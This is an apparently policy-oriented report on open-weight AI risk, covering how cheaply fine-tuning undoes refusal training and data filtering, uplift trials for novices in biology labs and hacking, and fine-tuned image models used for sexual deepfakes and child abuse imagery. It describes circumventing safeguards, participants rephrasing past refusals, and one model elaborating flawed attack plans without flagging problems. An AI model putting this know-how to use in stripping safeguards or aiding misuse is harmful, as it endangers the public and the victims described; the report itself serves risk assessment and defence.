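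Filtering lasts longer than refusal training because a few examples can reverse a model's tendency to refuse, while teaching it the missing facts takes a lot of text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that properties of the weights other than the missing facts can also affect how quickly a filtered model recovers.

The resistance looks much less impressive in dollars. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of those used to pretrain the models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run of that size takes about 10 hours on an Nvidia H200 card and costs about $50, which almost anyone could afford. They treat that much training as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point. The estimate doesn't include the work of finding suitable text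 or the knowledge needed to use it.

### Filtering models of biology

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, learns to predict missing amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. Such models are useful in medicine, and their developers typically publish the weights. They are also much smaller than the leading chatbots, which makes them cheaper to modify.

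Developers have mostly relied on filtering training data to make these models safer. The training data for Evo 2, which works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3's developers left many viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. To test how well this filtering holds up, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

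Filtering worked better on larger models. When predicting how mutations affect proteins, filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. That is close to what a developer would want, although the effect was uneven across viruses. On another test, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the performance lost to filtering at the largest model size, so filtering had much less effect on many other viruses.

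Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which would cost $47 to $79. The model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain.

| Safeguard | Model | Computing cost to undo | Specialist data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, 2023 | Chat model, 70 billion weights | Under $200 | Very little |
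| Biology text left out, 2025 | Text model, 6.9 billion weights | About $50 | About 305 million tokens |
| Viral proteins left out, 2026 | Protein model, 3 billion weights | $47–79 | Sequences from the missing families |

The filtered models in the table were 10 to 23 times smaller than the models with refusal training, so each training step cost less. This difference may be why filtering appears no stronger than refusal training. If a filtered 70-billion-weight text model needed the same 305 million tokens, undoing the filter would cost about $500.

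Nobody knows whether a larger model would need the same number of tokens to restore what filtering removed. In the protein models, the number rose with size. The largest had 4.6 times as many weights as the next largest and needed three to six times as many tokens. An earlier study of text models found that the share of pretraining tokens needed fell with size. If the protein result holds for text, filtering will protect large models better than these small experiments suggest.

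Developers can also raise the cost by combining filtering with training that makes the model worse at the filtered subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical text, applying the extra training at intervals. To recover the medical knowledge, a model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one that had only been through filtering. A twentyfold increase would raise a $50 fine-tuning bill to $1,000. But medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, and the method has not yet been shown to work on large models.

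O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote biology papers to contain false information and trained the model on them, but this often increased the model's score on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false biology made the model better at guessing.

### When the knowledge comes from outside

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but a user can still supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, with help from an AI model, and gave the models a summary containing the answer to each question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking made models fail it, which is a reason to use both methods together, but none of the defences held when models were both fine-tuned and given the summaries.

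This matters more in 2026 than it would have in 2023, because an agent with a search tool can find information that the user hasn't supplied. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

A partial answer to this objection is that if a model can find the information with a search engine, the person using it can too, so the model adds less. Fine-tuning and looking things up can get around a filter only if the misuser can get the information somewhere. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is rare, unpublished or hard to recognise as relevant. It does less to limit a model's ability to explain a difficult paper or combine several, which may be the help a novice needs most.

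How much data a developer removes also matters. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. When it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same cut, the two did about equally well at biology. Halving the data apparently left enough to learn from. Taking the studies together, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole scientific fields. It seems not to work for narrow scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

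Filtering out knowledge that a terrorist could misuse also takes it away from legitimate users such as virologists. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that developers would often rather control who gets an answer than remove knowledge from the model, but it considers filtering safer while safeguards added later remain so weak. It also suggests that a developer could train the missing knowledge back into a separate version at reasonable cost. The developer could then offer that version only to people it trusts, although this works only if the weights stay on its own machines.

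### Hacking ability in the Kimi models

Hacking is harder to filter than biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skills as fixing it. Two of Moonshot's open-weight models show how this has gone in practice.

Kimi K3 had little protection to remove. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of the version on Moonshot's own service and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). To measure the full ability of the American closed models, the institutes had to have those models' safeguards switched off.

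In one test, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for about half of the flaws.

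The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some important respects, because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure that a route existed.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking-related data and exercises from its training while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

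Moonshot compared the result with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

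The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more than Kimi K3 had three months earlier. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. The remaining gain presumably came from general improvement in programming. A misuser who wants better performance can also use DeepSeek's open model, which scored higher than the released Kimi.

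Moonshot's measure also differs somewhat from the one O'Brien and colleagues tested. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Whatever K3 learned about hacking in its original pretraining is therefore probably still in the weights, and further training might bring it out. The score of 81% is for the model as Moonshot published it and doesn't measure tamper resistance.

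Even so, Moonshot gave up some performance to make an open release less dangerous, and it measured the loss. Other developers could do the same and compare results. The safeguard would probably have been more effective if Moonshot had started before pretraining, but that would have required training a new model from scratch.

### What a fine-tuning service can check

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the company can look for problems by inspecting the training data before the job starts and by testing the finished model before the customer gets to use it. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI screened for explicitly harmful examples in the data customers uploaded to fine-tune GPT-4o.

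Screening the data isn't enough, because harmless examples can also weaken refusals. The company also needs to test the finished model, and one quick test may mislead. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the fulfilment rate varied by up to nine percentage points with identical data, so a model near the company's limit could pass or fail by luck. Repeating the test would help. These checks are still no guarantee, as Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have also shown weaknesses in closed models through fine-tuning services. If a bad model gets through, the company can still watch how the customer uses it, check who the customer is and shut the model off.

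A downloaded model gets none of these checks. The person fine-tuning it chooses the data and decides whether to test the result, and the developer doesn't learn that the new version exists. The developer has to do all its testing before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and guess what other people will try.

Releasing a model in stages gives outsiders some time to test it before the weights are public. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their evaluation in between, which left four days to act on the results. With more time, a developer could fix a problem that testers found or decide to keep the weights private.

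A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o when outside testing found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

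## Trials with people: how much AI helps novices

A model that no longer refuses requests is dangerous only if the person using it can act on its answers. Two large biology studies from 2026 tested how much AI helps novices, and their results seem to conflict. Novices with AI did several times better than those without it in one study, but completed the main task slightly less often in the other.

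### The first trials

The first well-known trials, which RAND and OpenAI published in early 2024, involved only written work. Participants worked on plans for a biological attack, with or without AI, and experts graded what they wrote. RAND found no significant difference between the groups. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but chance could explain both gains.

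In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the uplift was large enough to influence Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. In groups this small, though, one or two unusually able people can shift the average a lot.

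Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps novices do the lab work itself. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab attempted a common procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five using only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which a lone attacker could not count on.

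### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

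Three of the five tasks made up the core workflow, which used a harmless virus to simulate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. For the internet-only group, Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

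| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

AI seemed to help most with cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), one of the three core tasks. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one among all participants would appear about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

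The gap among regular attenders passes the 5% test (P = 0.025), but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only if the analysis includes everyone assigned to them. Once it leaves out people who stopped coming, the groups may differ in other ways, such as how many discouraged people stayed.

### Four successes against five

The core workflow had only nine successes in total, too few to conclude that AI doesn't help novices.

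Suppose AI doubled the chance of success, from 4% to 8%. In a trial of this size, about three people would succeed without AI and about six with it, but chance could easily change either number by two or three. In about 18% of such trials, the AI group would have no more successes than the group without AI.

Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two success rates. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its normal level or raising it to more than two and a half times that level. In percentage points, the same counts are compatible with anything from a success rate about 10 points lower with AI to one about 7 points higher.

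The trial was too small because the work was much harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result does count strongly against a gain of more than 20 percentage points, the size of gain they had designed the trial to detect.

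Specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the effect, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results. They saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the trial results may not explain all of this change. The same forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

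Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

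Partial progress followed the same pattern. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent evidence, because someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Still, AI probably helped people start the tasks and get further, even if few finished.

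### Answering questions instead

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on computers. The novices answered difficult questions or wrote code, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With AI they were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87.

That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices answered correctly roughly three and a half times as often with AI, but they still got most questions wrong. Accuracy without AI was so low partly because several of the tests asked people to pick out every true statement from a list, which is very hard to do by guessing.

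On a test of virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, though, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so much of the searching that AI might have helped with was already done. This suggests that AI helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right information. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is shaky.

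The AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Many novices must have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. They did better when they deferred more to the AI, but a novice can't easily tell when to defer. Even those who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

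Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure counts everyone who gave no sign of difficulty in what they wrote, including anyone who met a refusal, rephrased the question and never mentioned it. Some questions may also have looked too much like ordinary biology to trigger a refusal. The figure is still a poor result for the safeguards, but it doesn't show that nine in ten participants got around them.

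### Why the results differ

Newer models can't explain the clash. Both studies used mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

AI helped less in the laboratory, even though Active Site's participants there used models without safety classifiers and Scale AI's participants used models with safeguards. If safeguards were the main difference between the trials, AI should have helped more in the laboratory.

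Differences between the participants may explain some of this. Active Site recruited around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI. Some of Scale AI's participants already had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models. The written tests also relied on only ten people, so a few unusual participants could have affected the size of the gain. These ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and each answered many questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the other 47 participants, who were programmers with a scientific or technical background.

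The biggest difference is probably the type of work. A chatbot produces written answers, so a novice can raise their score on a written task by copying them. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in many participants' answers, which were longer and had the step-by-step style of AI text. A chatbot can't handle a sample or notice a problem in the room. It can only respond to a description or a photograph, and 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image.

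The two studies also define success differently. Participants in Scale AI's study earned points for each correct answer. Participants in Active Site's study had to succeed at three tasks to complete the core workflow, and they could not start one of those tasks until they had finished cell culture. AI could therefore help with most of the steps without more people completing the workflow.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

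Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down. An experienced biologist may recognise an unhealthy culture at a glance without being able to list every sign. If novices fail because they lack this kind of knowledge, a chatbot trained on every textbook won't help them much.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different things. They cite an existing division into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like a steady hand. Communal knowledge is spread across a team. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but often nobody has done so, or the text is hard to find. AI is most likely to help with the last kind.

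Jia and colleagues at SecureBio also rank skills by how long they take to learn. In their judgement, basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They conclude that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse, because hundreds of thousands of people have learned the basic skills at school, at work or as a hobby.

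In Active Site's trial, 55% of the internet group managed cell culture, which specialists had expected to be hard for beginners because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some knowledge that is hard to put into words is easy to show on video. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the core workflow in eight weeks, so a beginner who picks up the basics may still be unable to do the whole job.

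Wrong advice also held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat records and laboratory notebooks of Active Site's AI group. They focused on one core task that began with choosing the right materials, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis found that 56 people chose correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task. By that count, most of the failures would have happened in the hands-on part.

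Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. If only those 29 had a real chance of finishing, and 12 did, the success rate in the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

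This matters because bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their evidence comes only from putting questions to newer models, so the greater uplift remains a prediction about what people would achieve.

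Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. Turner notes that the work doesn't show novices could use such a system for anything dangerous.

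Active Site also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to order materials, some of which suppliers may screen. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. But an attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

### Trials that can't keep up

AI companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. METR (2026), whose staff helped run the trial, reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. One leading set of biology test questions cost more, an estimated $2.9 million, and METR sees a shortage of people who can organise such trials as a bigger problem than money. It suggests running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release.

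That schedule works for a closed model because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a danger three months after release. METR acknowledges that the schedule doesn't work for irreversible releases, which include the release of any open-weight model.

Anthropic has run smaller trials of newer models, but the participants were trained biologists. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial in which people with PhD-level training were asked to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. None of them had worked on weapons or defence. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail.

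The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group appears to have done better than the Opus 4.6 group partly because it had four days instead of three, or because results from groups of ten vary by chance. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than six people with only the internet, but every procedure had at least one critical error. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors when it worked alone as an agent, so the biologists seem to have added little.

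In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both likely to work and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. A novice probably wouldn't catch such a mistake, though a specialist might.

Ordinary customers may also get less help than the participants did, because Anthropic removed safeguards for these trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models describes extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks in the general-use version.

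### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Some were novices, and others had technical skills, including some background in security. RAND randomly gave half of the participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

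Each participant faced three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the two harder ones, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most of the estimates, including those for speed, were too uncertain to rule out chance.

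AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic skill, or enough encouragement, to keep going. In Active Site's trial, too, AI helped more people get started than finish. This could matter for misuse even when few people succeed, because beginners who don't give up early have more time to learn.

Safeguards hindered participants more often in RAND's study than in Scale AI's. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, had to ask at least three more times. A model that didn't refuse might therefore have helped participants more than RAND measured.

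The result was out of date within months. In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions with no useful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

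Participants using chatbots had to understand each suggestion, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong. The agent did all of that itself. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems likely, but the agent's instructions came from researchers who knew the challenges and could recognise a stuck program. A trial with real novices would show how often they succeed. The practice systems also had no one defending them, so the result applies more to unmonitored computers than to those of a well-run company.

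### Who gains more

RAND's trial suggests that novices gain more from AI than skilled people do, but in OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A much larger set of results comes from a hacking competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers data on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably, while less skilled teams did less well. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the largest gain was for mid-career teams on problems of medium difficulty, where those with AI did 3.89 times as well as those without. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage in problems solved was smaller, at 1.7 times.

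These accounts don't indicate that Hack The Box assigned AI at random, so the teams that used agents may already have been more skilled or more motivated. The data therefore don't show that AI caused the differences, let alone that it "hinders" beginners.

These findings fit together better once the difficulty of the task comes into it. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success on some task:

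| Who attempts it | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone far below the level needed | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Someone close to it | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| Someone well above it | 90% | 96% | 6 points |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. People who can almost do a task gain the most in percentage points. On an easy task those people are novices, which fits the result for RAND's easiest attack. Novices gain little on a hard task, because the people who can almost do it already have some training.

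For the most serious harms, this suggests paying more attention to people with partial expertise, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses. There are fewer of them than novices, but each is more likely to succeed. Laboratory trials with them would be harder to run. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new.

The table also applies only when a person does the work and AI assists. An agent that completes a task by itself gives everyone roughly the same chance of success, so the people who started with the lowest chance gain the most. Agents may already have been working this way in RAND's practice attacks, but not in the laboratory tasks of 2025.

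### From ready-made models to custom ones

These trials measured how much novices were helped by models and tools that someone else had built. None asked novices to fine-tune a model or build an agent for a harmful task. The closest case is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), in which an undergraduate with no hacking experience used an agent framework on challenges from a national competition. The student didn't build the framework, and the study can't measure uplift because it had only one participant and no comparison group.

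Any claim about how much a custom system would help a novice is therefore an inference from these trials, and its reliability depends on what the person wants to change.

For someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse, Active Site's trial is a reasonable guide, since its participants used models without safety classifiers. In mid-2025, such a model would probably have done little to help a novice finish the laboratory work. By late 2026, the best open-weight models had overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, so a novice with a copy altered not to refuse may well get better advice than those participants did. It is unknown how much more progress the novice would make in the laboratory as a result.

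The trials offer much less guidance about people who want to give a model a new ability. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that make fewer errors than the general ones in their trial, but they didn't test whether novices could use them. Someone building such a model would also have to judge its answers, and in Scale AI's study, when novices with AI felt certain of an answer, they were still wrong more than half the time.

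The same problem is smaller in hacking, because an attack on a practice system either works or it doesn't. A novice can see whether it worked without understanding it, and if it fails, an agent can use the failure to try again.

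## Observed misuse: sexual images from fine-tuned image models

Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest case in which fine-tuning by ordinary users has already harmed others. The models used generate images from written descriptions, and good open-weight ones have been available since 2022. These models can generate a convincing person, but not a particular private individual if their training data included few or no pictures of that individual.

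An adapter, the small file that LoRA produces, can add a specific person's likeness to an image model that lacks it. Once someone has trained the adapter on a modest number of pictures of that person, anyone with the same base model can use it to make as many images of them as they like, without training anything.

People who make sexual images with fine-tuned models do not face the obstacles that stopped most novices in the laboratory trial. They need no materials or specialist knowledge, and they can tell whether an image is convincing by looking at it. Once the image exists, few further steps have to succeed for it to do harm.

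### Adapters that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the best count of these files. It counts every model variant that users had tagged "Celebrity" on a large site for sharing image models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt first checked that the tag almost always meant a variant built to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these variants, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRA adapters.

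Because uploaders choose their own tags, the researchers also labelled a second set by hand. It contained 15,349 variants of two popular families of open-weight image models, taken from the same site and Hugging Face, and excluded files with few downloads. Based on their names and descriptions, about 2,080 of these variants depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women.

Most of the popular targets were famous. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult film performers and 13 internet personalities. But the tag also covered little-known people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In the hand-labelled set, the researchers found no mention of consent from anyone depicted.

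No one knows how many of these files people used to make sexual images. The site banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that purpose. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude", but variants without either tag may also be used to make sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and his colleagues made no images, so they couldn't check what the variants produced.

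The study reports that making an adapter takes as few as 20 pictures, a consumer-grade computer and about 15 minutes. The number of pictures comes from uploaders' descriptions and online guidance, and some of the most popular variants used around 200. The 15 minutes was advertised in a video tutorial. Nobody in the study timed a beginner, and the figure presumably leaves out learning the software and any failed attempts, much like the headline costs of fine-tuned text models. Even if a first attempt took a whole weekend, the barrier would still be low.

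The "Celebrity" variants came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had uploaded just one variant, while a single account had uploaded 975. Tips from other users came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per variant, so few uploaders can have been doing it for the tips. The data do not include the uploaders' technical training.

Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. Someone may download fifty files and use none, or download one and make thousands of images, and several files may depict the same woman. The study also covers only public files, and a person who trains an adapter on pictures of a classmate or a former partner has little reason to publish it. The sample therefore probably over-represents famous women and misses many of the private individuals whom the technique newly puts at risk.

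The timing also suggests that cheap fine-tuning only partly explains the uploads. LoRA had been public since 2021, but uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight image model came out. By December, 44% of the adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined for that model on the main site depicted identifiable people. As with text models, the same small amount of training achieved more on a stronger base model.

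### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes people using the same technique to make child sexual abuse material. The foundation is a British organisation with legal permission to search for this material and get it removed. On one hidden forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 models for producing it, including some trained to depict known victims of abuse. They had earlier found one offender sharing models of 128 victims.

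One victim, whom the foundation calls Olivia, was between three and eight years old when her abuser recorded his abuse of her. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained adapters on those recordings and shared them for free, so strangers can produce new images of her as a child.

The foundation judges that adapters moved production from technical specialists to ordinary users. It bases this on what analysts see in offenders' forums, because nobody has measured offenders' technical backgrounds. The forums also contain some evidence that skill still matters. One member described practising for many hours before the results were any good, and skilled makers still sell their work.

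*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The 40% increase starts from a low year, because the number of still images fell by more than a third in 2025. The foundation counted 8,029 images and videos together that year, which *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports as 14% more than in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, of which only 13 were videos, compared with 3,443 videos in 2025. At the pace of early 2026, however, the full-year total would be about 12,600 images, well above either earlier year.

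According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the foundation received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193. One report can lead to a large set of images, and some creators make many pictures of the same child. Measured by reports, the problem grew by 154% in 2025, but other counts show growth of 14% or, for still images, a decline.

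All these figures count only what analysts found, and analysts can't look behind paywalls or in encrypted spaces (Euronews, 2026). They also classify an image as AI-generated only when its source or the information attached to the file indicates it. As fakes improve, analysts are more likely to record them as photographs, which would hold down the AI count even while production rose. The true number is almost certainly higher than the count, but nobody knows by how much. The totals also combine material from every kind of AI tool, so they don't show how much came from fine-tuned models.

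### What young people report

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking possible victims directly. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about fake nude images for a March 2025 report (Thorn, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Thorn's research found one young person in 17 had been a target and one in eight knew somebody who had.

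Thorn's newest survey, published in July 2026, covers 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Thorn (2026) reports that nearly half of the teenagers had experienced some kind of sexual interaction online. That category includes fake nudes, but also sharing real ones and being blackmailed with them, so the figure doesn't show how common fakes are.

A much larger study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, estimated that pictures of at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries were turned into sexual fakes in a single year. In some of those countries, this happened to one child in 25.

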